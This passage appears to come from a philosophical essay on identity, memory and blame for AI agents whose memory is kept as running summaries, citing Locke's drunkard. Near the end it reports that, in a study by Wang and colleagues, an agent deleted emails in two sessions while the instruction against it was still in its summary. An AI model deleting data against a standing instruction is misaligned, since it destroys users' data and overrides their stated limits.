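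The chain view also doesn't explain whether an agent will follow an earlier instruction, because a chain can continue through some details while the program deletes others. The shop's agent may be the same on Friday as on Monday because of a series of notes about image formats, even though the instruction about the payment page was deleted on Tuesday. As the same agent, it is still bound by that instruction, but it can follow it only if the instruction itself is still in its memory on Friday.

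Blame is a separate question, and both identity and memory might bear on it. Locke's drunkard could not prove that he had forgotten what he did, but an agent's forgetting is often easier to prove. Wang and colleagues could check whether each summary still contained the instruction. An agent cannot claim to have forgotten the instruction if it deleted emails while the instruction was still in its summary, as happened in two sessions.
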